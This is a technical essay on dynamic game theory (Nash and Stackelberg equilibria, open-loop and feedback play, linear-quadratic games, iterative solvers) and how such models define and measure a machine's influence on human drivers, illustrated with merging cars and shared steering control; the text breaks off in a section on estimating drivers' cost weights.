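# What solvable dynamic games can and cannot show about AI influence on people

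## Dynamic games and what influence means in them

A dynamic game is a mathematical model in which two or more players act on a shared state over time, each pursuing its own objective. Engineers use these games to design machines that work close to people, such as self-driving cars, steering aids and robot arms. The models also give an exact meaning to the claim that a machine influenced a person. That makes them interesting for AI systems that have no body and affect people through words, though how far the definition applies to those systems is an open question.

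Take a self-driving car on a ramp that has to merge in front of a human driver. The car is the machine and the driver is the person. The state $x_t$ holds everything about the scene at time step $t$ that matters for what happens next: here, the position, heading and speed of both cars. At each step the machine takes an action $u_t^M$ and the person takes an action $u_t^P$, each a mix of steering and acceleration, and together these produce the next state:

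$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t^M, u_t^P).$$

Neither player controls the state alone. Play lasts for a horizon of $T$ steps, a few seconds in the case of a merge, and each player $i$ (either $M$ or $P$) adds up a cost along the way:

$$J^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^i(x_t, u_t^M, u_t^P) + g_{T+1}^i(x_{T+1}).$$

Many robotics papers write rewards instead, which are costs with the sign reversed.

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes into a realistic cost. Each driver's cost has terms for holding a preferred speed, staying in lane and driving smoothly. Other terms depend on nearby vehicles. One penalises a short gap to the car ahead, another grows when two cars on their present courses would come close within the next 1.5 seconds, and a steep barrier penalises contact. The paper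 fits ten parameters per vehicle to recordings of 819 vehicles in Washington, D.C., so a pushy driver and a patient one end up with different costs. It presents the game's solution as a way of computing how conflicts resolve, "not as a claim that drivers solve games", and that caution seems right for the whole field.

A policy $\pi^i$ is a rule for what player $i$ does in each situation it can observe. The game's information structure specifies what each player can observe and when, and it determines whether influence can appear in the model at all.

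### Best responses and equilibria

The person's best response to a machine policy is the policy that gives the person the lowest cost against it:

$$BR^P(\pi^M) = \arg\min_{\pi^P} J^P(\pi^M, \pi^P).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player can gain by changing its own alone:

$$\pi^{M*} \in BR^M(\pi^{P*}), \qquad \pi^{P*} \in BR^P(\pi^{M*}).$$

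Suppose the merge comes down to one choice each, with these invented costs (the machine's first, then the person's):

| | Person yields | Person keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine merges now | 0, 1 | 10, 10 |
| Machine waits | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria. In one, the machine merges and the person yields; in the other, the machine waits and the person drives on. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not determine which one will occur.

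Order of play does. In a Stackelberg game a leader commits first and a follower then gives its best response. With the machine as leader, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi^M} J^M\big(\pi^M, BR^P(\pi^M)\big).$$

If the machine visibly commits to merging, the person does best by yielding, and the machine's loss is 0. If the person commits first to keeping speed, the machine waits and its loss is 2. Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Smooth Game Theory*, makes the same point with two office mates who each decide whether to commute. The game has two equilibria when they choose simultaneously, and if one moves first, that choice determines which equilibrium they reach. Khakpour and colleagues cite recordings of real traffic that contain both simultaneous and sequential responses.

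### Open-loop and feedback play

An open-loop player fixes its whole plan at the start, from the initial state. A feedback player looks at the state at every step and reacts:

$$\text{open-loop: } u_t^i = \gamma_t^i(x_1), \qquad \text{feedback: } u_t^i = \pi_t^i(x_t).$$

Open-loop and feedback solutions give the same trajectory when there is a single decision-maker and no disturbances. With several players who have different goals, the trajectories generally differ even when nothing unforeseen happens, as *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) explains.

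In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, the machine optimises against a fixed list of the person's future actions. It cannot account for the driver braking in response to the car edging left, because the list stays the same whatever the car does. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, names this as the drawback of the open-loop Nash formulation. In a feedback equilibrium, the machine optimises against the person's policy, so it can choose to edge left in order to make the driver brake.

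Fridovich-Keil points out that in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, any term that penalizes one player for the other player's effort has no effect on the open-loop solution. If an engineer adds a penalty to the car's cost for making the human driver brake hard, the feedback plan changes but the open-loop plan does not.

Many practical systems predict what a person will do and then plan around that prediction, instead of solving a game. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, object that such a planner cannot discover strategies that work through other people's reactions, and that it may be unsafe to trust a forecast such as "the pedestrian will get out of the way". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states more generally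 that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct while their policies stay fixed, but not once they are learning too.

Real drivers fall between the two extremes. In the model of Khakpour and colleagues, drivers react to where the other car was a moment ago, with a delay of zero to three seconds fitted separately for each driver. In other cases, the merging car may be in the driver's blind spot while its sensors track the driver throughout. Janani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, work out equilibria for this kind of one-sided observation, at least where dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic.

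Feedback solutions also remain equilibria from any state the game might reach, whereas an open-loop plan stops being optimal as soon as something pushes the cars off the expected path. However, feedback equilibria are much harder to compute.

### Why the general problem is hard

Let $V_t^i(x)$ be the cost that player $i$ still has ahead of it when the game stands at state $x$ at time $t$. A feedback Nash equilibrium satisfies

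$$V_t^i(x) = g_t^i\big(x, \pi_t^M(x), \pi_t^P(x)\big) + V_{t+1}^i\big(f_t(x, \pi_t^M(x), \pi_t^P(x))\big),$$

with the two policies best responses to each other at every state and every step. The solver starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards. The trouble is that the machine's value depends on the person's policy, which comes from minimising the person's value, which depends in turn on the machine's policy. Neither equation has a solution without the other.

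If both players had the same goal, one value function would be enough, and a central planner could treat the problem as ordinary optimal control. One function would also be enough if their goals were exactly opposed, with one player minimizing it and the other maximizing it. In a merge, both drivers want to avoid a crash but each would rather go first, so each needs a separate value function. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a set of coupled nonlinear partial differential equations, the Hamilton–Jacobi equations. *Linearly Solvable Continuous-Time General-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (Tomar and Tanaka, 2026) describes these as often analytically intractable and numerically challenging.

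Besides the coupling, the size of the state space makes these games hard to solve. The standard numerical approach lays a grid over the state space and computes the values at every grid point. Two cars with four state variables each give eight variables, so a coarse grid with ten points per variable has 100 million points. Adding a third car raises that to a trillion. Computing time and memory both grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Grid-based solvers become impractical beyond "a handful of state dimensions", according to *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions* (2025), and collision avoidance adds to the difficulty by introducing jumps in the players' values and policies.

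Some methods get around this problem. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, trained neural networks to approximate the values in games with 9 and 13 dimensions. Tomar and Tanaka found a family of games in which a change of variables splits the coupled equations into separate linear ones, which a computer can solve without a grid by simulating random paths. But each player's cost must rise (or fall) when it favours the same routes as the others, which suits congestion better than players competing for one gap.

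Researchers mostly rely on three simplifications to make dynamic games solvable. In linear-quadratic games, the state changes linearly and every cost is quadratic, which reduces each value function to a matrix of coefficients. In leader-follower games, one player commits first, so the other faces an ordinary optimisation problem. In partially observed games, part of the state is hidden, such as whether the driver intends to yield. These games remain manageable when the hidden part is small enough for a player to track with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility.

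### What a machine can change in a person

An AI can influence a person's next action by changing the state, without changing the person's policy. When the car edges towards the lane line, the driver brakes because the same policy returns a different action in the new state. Robot planners already use this effect. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that choose actions to steer a person into situations where the person's next move reveals their goal.

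The same manoeuvre may also change a driver's beliefs. A driver who has seen the car back off twice may conclude that it always backs off, or that its sensors are poor. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to individual users, notes that even short interactions can leave people with mistaken ideas about a robot's competence, authority or intent. The driver's new belief may not affect their behaviour until the next ramp.

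After twenty merges, the driver may have stopped braking and started closing the gap. The driver's lasting way of responding, $\pi^P$, has then changed. Whether the model treats this as a change of policy or only a change of action depends on the horizon. If the game covers all twenty merges and the driver's policy takes in the whole history, then "brake at first, close the gap later" is a single unchanging policy. If the game covers only one merge, the model leaves out the adaptation.

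The last kind of influence is on preferences. The driver used to care about getting home quickly and now also cares about not letting robot cars in. In the notation above, the cost $J^P$ has changed. A standard dynamic game cannot represent that change, because both cost functions are fixed before play begins. To represent it, a modeller has to make the person's goals part of the state that the machine's actions can change.

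### Two definitions of influence

In the broad sense, influence is any change that the machine's behaviour causes in what a person does, believes or wants. The change may be intended or accidental, helpful or harmful. The word has this sense here unless stated otherwise. Researchers measure influence on behaviour by removing the robot from the scene and checking whether the person acts differently, or by measuring how far the person's behaviour departs from some normal course.

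*Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures influence statistically, by how much a robot's recent movements help to predict where a person will stand next, beyond what the person's own past predicts. In conversations through a remotely controlled robot, people stepped back once the robot had finished advancing, and followed as soon as it began to retreat. The measure does not consider what the robot gained. It also does not establish causation, because a turn in the conversation could have led both the robot and the person to move. The data come from only six participants and about 15 minutes of talk.

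Robotics often uses a narrower sense. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, start from a baseline pair of policies, $\pi_0^M$ and $\pi_0^P$. A new machine policy $\pi_1^M$, which the person meets with policy $\pi_1^P$, counts as influential when the person's policy differs from the baseline and the machine does better. In terms of expected costs:

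$$\pi_1^P \neq \pi_0^P \quad \text{and} \quad J^M(\pi_1^M, \pi_1^P) < J^M(\pi_0^M, \pi_0^P).$$

They argue that people deviate from their normal behaviour around robots all the time, and that much of this deviation means nothing. Tying influence to the machine's reward also gives the engineer something to optimise, which a list of every deviation does not.

Taken literally, though, the two conditions do not require the machine's gain to come from the change in the person, but the same paper's informal account does. A driver who has always braked for merging cars and brakes for this one has not changed policy, so the conditions exclude the most familiar case of influence on the road.

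The larger omission is every effect on people that brings the machine no gain. Suppose the car hovers at the lane line while it waits for a gap. The driver alongside grows nervous, drops back and is tailgated for the next mile. The car merges when it would have anyway and is no better or worse off. It has influenced the driver in the broad sense but not in the narrow one. The narrow sense also excludes a nudge that backfires, such as when the driver speeds up to close the gap and leaves the car worse off.

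Sagheb and colleagues worry that cars which keep cutting in will make human drivers more aggressive, and they point to people's new expectations about how closely they can follow autonomous vehicles. If the same car meets the same driver again, its own cost will reflect that aggression, provided its planning horizon is long enough. But its cost will not reflect the driver's aggression toward a cyclist, however long the horizon, unless a designer has included the cyclist in the cost function.

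Either definition also needs a baseline against which to measure the change. For any plan the robot car might follow, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) compares the lowest cost the human driver could still achieve with the lowest cost the driver could have achieved under an alternative. It considers three alternatives, in which the robot car is absent, is there only to help the driver, or keeps doing what it had been doing. The result can depend heavily on which one is used. If the robot car could have braked to open a gap for a driver changing lanes but didn't, it has raised that driver's cost relative to the helpful alternative, but perhaps not relative to the other two.

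## How linear-quadratic games are solved and used to approximate driving

A linear-quadratic (LQ) game is one of the few dynamic games in which an engineer can compute both players' value functions exactly. The state changes linearly and each player pays a quadratic cost:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B^M u_t^M + B^P u_t^P,$$

$$J^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( x_t^\top Q^i x_t + (u_t^i)^\top R^i u_t^i \right) + x_{T+1}^\top Q_{T+1}^i x_{T+1}.$$

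The state now holds deviations from a target, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane. The matrix $A$ describes how the deviations evolve if neither player acts, and $B^M$ and $B^P$ describe how each player's action changes them. $Q^i$ sets the penalty player $i$ places on each deviation, and $R^i$ sets the penalty it places on effort. Both players know all these matrices and see the state at every step.

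### Working backwards from the last step

Once the last action is over, only the final cost remains, and it is quadratic in the state. Suppose the cost still ahead at step $t+1$ is also quadratic, $V_{t+1}^i(x) = x^\top Z_{t+1}^i x$. At step $t$ the machine then minimises

$$(u_t^M)^\top R^M u_t^M + x_{t+1}^\top Z_{t+1}^M x_{t+1},$$

taking the person's action at that same step as given. Setting the derivative to zero gives

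$$R^M u_t^M + (B^M)^\top Z_{t+1}^M \left( A x_t + B^M u_t^M + B^P u_t^P \right) = 0.$$

The person has a matching equation with $R^P$, $B^P$ and $Z_{t+1}^P$. Both equations are linear, so both actions are linear in the state: $u_t^i = -K_t^i x_t$. The matrices $K_t^M$ and $K_t^P$ are the players' gains, and they solve

$$\begin{bmatrix} R^M + (B^M)^\top Z_{t+1}^M B^M & (B^M)^\top Z_{t+1}^M B^P \\ (B^P)^\top Z_{t+1}^P B^M & R^P + (B^P)^\top Z_{t+1}^P B^P \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} K_t^M \\ K_t^P \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} (B^M)^\top Z_{t+1}^M A \\ (B^P)^\top Z_{t+1}^P A \end{bmatrix}.$$

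The off-diagonal blocks are the strategic part. Without them, each player would solve its own control problem and ignore the other. With the gains in hand, the state evolves as $x_{t+1} = F_t x_t$, where $F_t = A - B^M K_t^M - B^P K_t^P$, and the cost ahead at step $t$ is again quadratic:

$$Z_t^i = Q^i + (K_t^i)^\top R^i K_t^i + F_t^\top Z_{t+1}^i F_t.$$

In the coupled Riccati recursion, the solver starts from $Z_{T+1}^i = Q_{T+1}^i$ and works backward to the first step, alternating between computing the gains and the $Z$ matrices. The coupling that makes the general problem hard remains, but each step requires solving only one system of linear equations.

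The recursion also shows why a penalty on the other player's effort matters only under feedback. If the machine's objective penalizes the person's effort, $Z_t^M$ gains a term $(K_t^P)^\top R^{MP} K_t^P$. This term leaves the gains at step $t$ unchanged, because the machine takes the person's action at that step as given, but it changes the gains at earlier steps, when the machine can still move the state to reduce the person's later effort.

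*Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) states that a finite-horizon game has a unique feedback Nash equilibrium if and only if the linear system for the gains has a unique solution at every step. Nobody knows a general test on the matrices that guarantees this in advance, so in practice an engineer runs the recursion and checks each step. When the state and both actions are single numbers, the solution is always unique, because the determinant of the system is $R^M R^P + R^M (B^P)^2 Z_{t+1}^P + R^P (B^M)^2 Z_{t+1}^M$, which is positive whenever the effort weights $R^M$ and $R^P$ are positive.

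### A two-step example

Suppose the state is a single error $x$, and the machine and the person each add an action to it, so the next state is $x + u^M + u^P$. Each player's loss is the square of the state plus the square of that player's own action, summed over two steps, plus the square of the final state.

At the last step, each player's condition is $u^i + (x + u^M + u^P) = 0$. The players are identical, so each corrects 1/3 of the error and 1/3 remains. Each player's cost from that point on is $x^2 + x^2/9 + x^2/9 = \tfrac{11}{9}x^2$. At the first step, the condition therefore becomes $u^i + \tfrac{11}{9}(x + u^M + u^P) = 0$, and each player corrects 11/31 of the error.

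An open-loop player plans against a fixed list of the partner's actions. It therefore expects each extra unit of error it leaves after the first step to add one unit to the final error, unless it corrects that error itself. Its condition at the first step is $u_1^i + x_2 + x_3 = 0$. Since $x_3$ is again a third of $x_2$, this becomes $u_1^i + \tfrac{4}{3}x_2 = 0$, and each player corrects 4/11 of the initial error at the first step.

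The two calculations differ only in the numbers 11/9 and 4/3, which measure how much leftover error adds to a player's cost. The feedback player's number is smaller by 1/9 because the partner will see the leftover error and remove a third of it. So each player corrects a little less and leaves some of the work to the other. The table gives errors and actions as shares of the initial error, and costs as multiples of its square. The last row shows what the players would do if they minimised their total cost together.

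| | Each corrects at step 1 | Error left | Each corrects at step 2 | Final error | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 11/31 (0.355) | 9/31 | 3/31 | 3/31 | 1.229 |
| Open-loop | 4/11 (0.364) | 3/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1.223 |
| Joint minimum | 12/29 (0.414) | 5/29 | 2/29 | 1/29 | 1.207 |

Both players do slightly worse here with feedback strategies than with open-loop ones, even though feedback gives them more information. The differences come entirely from influence. The machine affects the person's second action by changing the error that the person finds.

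Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2025), in *Optimal Modified Feedback Strategies in LQ Games under Control Imperfections*, work out this channel for any two-player LQ game. If the machine departs from its equilibrium actions by $\Delta u_j^M$ at each step $j$, and both players otherwise keep their policies, the state at a later step $k$ shifts by

$$\Delta x_k = \sum_{j<k} F_{k-1} \cdots F_{j+1} B^M \Delta u_j^M,$$

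and the person's action shifts by $-K_k^P \Delta x_k$. In the example, a machine that leaves an extra 0.3 units of error at the first step gets an extra 0.1 units of correction from the person at the second. Rabbani and colleagues also show that the equilibrium policy is generally no longer the best one when the partner executes its actions imperfectly, for instance with a lag. A player that can measure the lag does better by correcting for it in advance.

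The person's gain depends on the machine's costs. If effort costs the machine four times as much, then at the last step the machine corrects only 1/9 of the error and the person corrects 4/9, up from 1/3. The person's policy changes because the model assumes that the person knows the machine's new costs. The model does not explain how the person would learn them.

The importance of the choice between open-loop and feedback equilibria depends on how strongly the players' costs are coupled. *Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) studies players who each control their own state and interact only through costs. The two kinds of equilibrium produce the same trajectories when no cost contains a term that mixes two players' states. A bound on the gap between them grows as the mixed terms grow. A cost on the distance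 between two cars is a mixed term, so the choice matters most when cars are negotiating for space.

### What can fail over an infinite horizon

When an interaction has no natural end, such as a long motorway drive, engineers look for gains that stay constant over time. Under standard assumptions, a single controller has only one such solution, and the backward recursion converges to it, but a game with two players may have several.

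When an error grows fivefold at each step if nobody acts, and two players have equal costs for error and effort, the game has three equilibria. In one, each player applies a correction of about 2.34 times the error. In another, one player applies 4.58 times the error and the other only 0.22 times, and in the third they swap. The unequal equilibria exist because a player's best response is to do little when the partner does nearly all the work, and to do nearly all of it when the partner does little. Salizzoni and colleagues ran the recursion on a close variant, in which effort costs one player twice as much as the other. It converged to one of two equilibria, depending on the cost attached to the final state. An engineer who picks that final cost for convenience may therefore also be choosing how the players divide the work.

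The number of equilibria can rise quickly with the number of players. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, compute up to $2^N - 1$ equilibria for $N$ players acting on a one-dimensional state, or 127 for seven players. The count was highest when the players had similar costs. They also find that some equilibria let the state grow without limit when the discount factor is low. Discounting is the common practice of giving later costs less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a player's total cost stays finite as long as the state grows by a factor of less than $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$ per step. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the total cost stays finite even when the state grows by 41% at every step.

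The recursion may also never converge. In simulations of randomly generated games, Salizzoni and colleagues saw it fall into repeating cycles or wander within bounds. Neither happened with a one-dimensional state, but both became more common as the dimension rose. The cycles matter for a receding-horizon planner, which solves a game over the next few seconds, carries out the first action and then solves again. The state stays under control if the players use the full cycle of policies, but it may not if they repeat only one of them. In one five-step cycle, repeating one of the policies would have made the system unstable.

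### From LQ games to nonlinear driving

Real cars do not fit the LQ form. A car's sideways motion depends on the sine of its heading multiplied by its speed, and the cost of nearly hitting another car is nothing like a parabola. The iterative LQ method of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gets around this by solving a long series of LQ games, each of which approximates the real game near the current guess. Each round goes as follows:

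1. Simulate the real, nonlinear dynamics under the players' current policies. This gives a reference trajectory with states $\hat{x}_t$ and actions $\hat{u}_t^i$.
2. Along that trajectory, replace the dynamics with a linear approximation and each player's cost with a quadratic one. Both now describe small deviations $\delta x_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$.
3. Solve the resulting LQ game backwards. Because the reference trajectory is not yet optimal, each policy has a constant correction $\alpha_t^i$ as well as a gain.
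4. Move part of the way towards the new policies, using $u_t^i = \hat{u}_t^i - K_t^i \delta x_t - \eta \alpha_t^i$ with a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1.
5. Stop if the trajectory has stopped changing, and otherwise begin again.

The step size matters because the approximation holds only near the reference trajectory. With $\eta = 1$, the new trajectory is often so far from the reference that the method diverges, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report that a value as small as 0.01 typically works. A single controller can choose its step by checking that its cost goes down. In a game, a step that lowers one player's cost may raise another's, so there is no obvious number to check. Khakpour and colleagues check the sum of all drivers' costs, though the drivers in their model do not try to minimize that sum.

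The method is fast. With $N$ players and $n$ state variables, solving the LQ game takes work proportional to $N^3 n^3$ at each time step. Going from two cars to three, with four variables per car, multiplies the work by about 11, a far smaller increase than with a grid. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, which had 14 state variables, in under a quarter of a second on a 2017 laptop.

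They also tried it on a small wheeled robot crossing a room with two people in it. The robot made a new plan every quarter of a second, and each plan took under 50 milliseconds to compute. When one person turned sharply in a way the game had not predicted, the robot changed course and kept its distance. But the robot's plans were based on the assumption that the people also wanted to avoid a collision, and the paper notes that this may make the plans less cautious than those of an ordinary planner.

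The method is fast, but it only searches near its starting guess. In one test, three simulated people had to swap places in a hallway too narrow for them all to pass at once. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues started the solver from 500 random guesses, and nearly all the results fell into three groups, which differed in who made room for whom. The researchers replaced six runs that did not converge. Five others settled on odd solutions in which people came within half a metre of each other, although they were penalised for coming within a metre.

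A converged solution is an equilibrium of the last LQ approximation, but it may not be an equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's cost depends on another's actions. Khakpour and colleagues therefore checked their solutions by holding the other cars' actions fixed and searching for a better plan for each driver in turn. In the runs that converged, 93–94% of drivers could not cut their cost by more than 1%. This is reassuring, but the check does not let the other cars react to the new plan, so it tests something closer to an open-loop equilibrium than a feedback one.

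The method's weaker point is that it does not always converge. When the model was given only each vehicle's route, the solver converged for 79 of the 96 vehicles that Khakpour and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. It ran out of iterations for 6 and got stuck for 11. *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (Fridovich-Keil, Rubies-Royo and Tomlin, 2019) tested 324 combinations of step-size settings on each of three traffic scenes and found the original method quite sensitive to them. The researchers then rewrote the cars' equations in coordinates that make the motion exactly linear, which leaves only the costs to approximate. This version converged more often, but the costs can be harder to handle in the new coordinates. A simple penalty on speed, for instance, develops a kink where the car stands still, which caused trouble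 at a roundabout until the researchers replaced the penalty.

Khakpour and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether the game element helps to predict real drivers. They compared their game with a version in which each driver plans against a fixed forecast of the others, and one in which all drivers minimise their total cost. All three used the same cost terms and solver. For vehicles with another vehicle nearby, the average position error was 7.62 metres for the game, 8.09 for the fixed-forecast version and 8.04 for the total-cost version. The differences nearly vanished for vehicles with no others nearby. Treating drivers as self-interested and mutually aware therefore improved predictions where drivers had others to respond to, as it should, but only by about 5%. Most of the error was in timing, and some of that arose because the recordings did not include the traffic lights.

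### Who yields to whom

The hallway test shows a problem that faster solvers do not fix. A finite LQ game has one feedback equilibrium, provided the gain equations are solvable, but a merge usually has at least two, one for each order of passing. The iterative method solves only LQ games, so it does not compare these equilibria. It converges to the one near its starting guess and returns that as the solution.

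*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) presents a solver of the same name that searches for open-loop equilibria. It combines the conditions for each player's plan to be optimal with the equations of motion, then solves the whole system with Newton's method, which repeatedly follows a linear approximation towards a solution. It treats collision avoidance as a hard limit. After each solution it increases the penalty on any remaining violation and solves again, until the violations are negligible. The iterative LQ method relies on a fixed penalty instead, which Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to increase tenfold for some intersection scenes. Over 1,000 randomised three-car merges, ALGAMES took 110 milliseconds on average, against 350 for iterative LQ, and both nearly always converged.

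Each ALGAMES plan is open-loop, so it leaves out how the other drivers would react to a change. Re-solving the game almost 70 times a second partly makes up for this. In simulated merges onto a crowded motorway, the solver put the merging car between the others in 96% of runs. A planner that assumed the other cars would keep a constant speed waited for every car to pass in 85% of runs.

When Le Cleac'h and colleagues started the ALGAMES solver from 20 random guesses, it found two different solutions to the same merge. The merging car went first in one and let the oncoming car go first in the other. The researchers also found a continuous range of solutions around one solution, and the main directions of variation each favoured some cars over the rest. Such a range can exist because, when two cars are right at the minimum distance, one of them has to adjust to keep it, and the equilibrium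 conditions don't determine how they split that adjustment. ALGAMES picks one solution from the range by giving the shared limit the same weight (Lagrange multiplier) in both cars' optimizations. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe this as a kind of fairness. It may be a sensible default, but it isn't based on observations of how drivers share the burden.

Other planners use an explicit rule to choose an equilibrium. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025), the planner searches for the one with the lowest weighted sum of costs. At an intersection, one robot goes first if its weight is at least 0.5, and otherwise the other does. This rule is easy to inspect, although the other driver has not agreed to the weights.

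Planning around one equilibrium is dangerous because the person may be playing a different one. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the street. In the best equilibrium for the car, it keeps its speed while they wait. If they cross anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family, so even a small chance of that makes keeping speed a bad choice. A more cautious outcome would be much safer and lower both sides' payoffs only slightly, but a planner that searches only for Nash equilibria will never find it because it is not one.

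Two self-driving cars can also get stuck. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of cars from the same company blocking each other at narrow intersections and in parking lots. Cars with identical software in a symmetric situation make identical choices, so both wait or both go. A fixed rule such as "I have priority" does not help if both cars apply it.

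Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested how often such mismatches persist by giving two cars the same solver but deliberately different starting guesses. At first, the two solvers predicted clearly different outcomes in about a third of 100 merges. As the cars drove and re-planned, the number of mismatches fell to two. One possible reason is that an equilibrium can become physically impossible as the cars move. In those two merges, each car kept its own solution. The result is encouraging, but both cars ran the same solver, and a human driver may have other goals.

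Qi and colleagues propose that a machine should keep all the acceptable outcomes open and let the other side's behaviour decide between them. Their controller continually updates an "opinion" about which outcome to pursue, and near a tipping point, small differences in the other side's movements push that opinion towards one outcome or another. This works as long as the other side is willing to settle on one of those outcomes.

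A solver's prediction that the driver will brake when the car edges over may depend as much on the starting guess as on anything about the driver. This is a problem for anyone using these models to predict influence.

### What the assumptions rule out

In an LQ game, the person's response is always proportional, so if the car drifts twice as far over the line, the driver corrects twice as hard. But many real responses have thresholds. For example, a driver ignores the car next to them until it comes too close, and then brakes sharply or honks.

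The iterative method can partly handle this because its gains vary along the trajectory, but it uses only the local slope. In the hallway game, the penalty for closeness is zero beyond one metre. If the current trajectory keeps two people further apart than that, the local LQ game contains no reaction between them, so the solver cannot detect that a step closer would make the other person move aside.

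The same flatness makes it hard to learn from data. Khakpour and colleagues could not estimate how strongly drivers avoid crossing traffic, because the term for it takes effect at around three metres and the recorded cars typically stayed on course to pass 9 to 13 metres apart. But when they simulated much tighter encounters, raising the term's weight from 100 to 1,000 cut the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. We can therefore learn little from ordinary traffic recordings about how people respond when a machine pushes them hard.

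Preferences also stay fixed, as in any standard dynamic game. If the driver's impatience were part of the state, the game would no longer be linear-quadratic, because multiplying impatience by a squared deviation makes the cost cubic. The iterative method could approximate such a game, but the modeller would have to supply an equation for how the machine's behaviour changes the driver's impatience.

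The LQ game also gives the machine no reason to probe the person. Suppose random noise $w_t$ with mean zero and covariance $W$ enters the state at each step, from wind or an uneven road. If $y$ is the state the players would otherwise have reached, the expected cost ahead is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y + w_t)^\top Z_{t+1}^i (y + w_t)\right] = y^\top Z_{t+1}^i y + \operatorname{tr}(Z_{t+1}^i W).$$

The noise adds a constant that no action can change, so the gains are the same as without noise. Both players see the full state and know each other's costs, so neither has anything to learn. Edging towards the lane line to learn whether the driver will let the car in makes sense only if something about the driver is hidden, as in LQ games with private information.

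## Shared control: a person and a machine acting on one vehicle

A driver and a steering aid sharing a steering wheel fit the linear-quadratic form better than two cars at a merge do. Both steer to keep the car near the middle of its lane, the deviations stay small, and they don't compete for a gap that only one can take.

In the usual form of shared control, called haptic shared control, the driver and an electric motor each apply a torque to the steering wheel, and the two torques add up. The driver feels the motor's pull and can overrule it by stiffening the arms, provided the designers have limited its strength. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies an alternative for cars with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A computer takes a weighted average of the steering angle the driver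 chooses and the angle a driving aid would choose. If the weights are equal and the aid's angle is zero, a driver who wants 10 degrees has to turn the wheel by 20. Li and colleagues assume that drivers learn the averaging rule through practice and plan around it, but they explored this only in simulation.

In the LQ model of haptic sharing, both players have the same matrix $B$, because they act on the same wheel:

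$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B\,(u_t^M + u_t^P).$$

For a car at constant speed whose tyres slip only a little, the state variables are the car's sideways velocity, rate of turn, displacement from the path and heading. Each player's cost penalizes errors in displacement and heading, as well as that player's own effort. A designer can make the aid more helpful by including the driver's effort in the aid's cost. The backward Riccati recursion then gives both players' gains.

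### How a stronger aid changes the person's share

One step and one error are enough to show the main effect. Let the next error be $x' = x + u^P + u^M$, and let player $i$ pay $q^i (x')^2 + (u^i)^2$. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

$$u^i = -q^i x', \qquad x' = \frac{x}{1 + q^P + q^M}.$$

When both weights are 1, each player corrects 1/3 of the error and 1/3 remains, as at the last step of the earlier two-step example. If the designer raises the machine's weight to 4, the machine corrects 4/6, the person corrects 1/6 and 1/6 remains. The person now corrects half as much as before and is left with half the error.

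The person's preferences have not changed. In both cases the person corrects half of what the machine leaves, but the machine used to leave 2/3 of the error and now leaves 1/3. The model therefore captures one real kind of influence, in which a person does less because the machine does more.

It also implies that this influence vanishes as soon as the aid is off. The person would go back to correcting 1/2 of the error, even if the aid had been making most of the correction for years. A real driver might be out of practice. Suppose that long disuse doubles the weight the person puts on effort, so that the person minimizes $(x')^2 + 2(u^P)^2$. The table gives the share of the error that remains after one step, with the machine's weight at 4 when the aid is on.

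| | Aid on | Aid off |
|---|---|---|
| Person in practice | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Person out of practice | 0.18 | 0.67 |

A driver's loss of skill hardly affects lane keeping while the aid is on, and becomes obvious only when the aid fails or hands over control. A linear-quadratic (LQ) game with fixed cost functions and a driver who never stops watching the road describes the reduced effort that might lead to lost skill, fading attention or growing dependence, but it cannot produce those effects.

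### Estimating the person's costs and designing the aid

An engineer designing an aid this way needs to know the driver's weights. The one-step formula suggests finding them by dividing the person's correction by the error that remains. This correctly gives 1 whether the machine's weight is 1 or 4.

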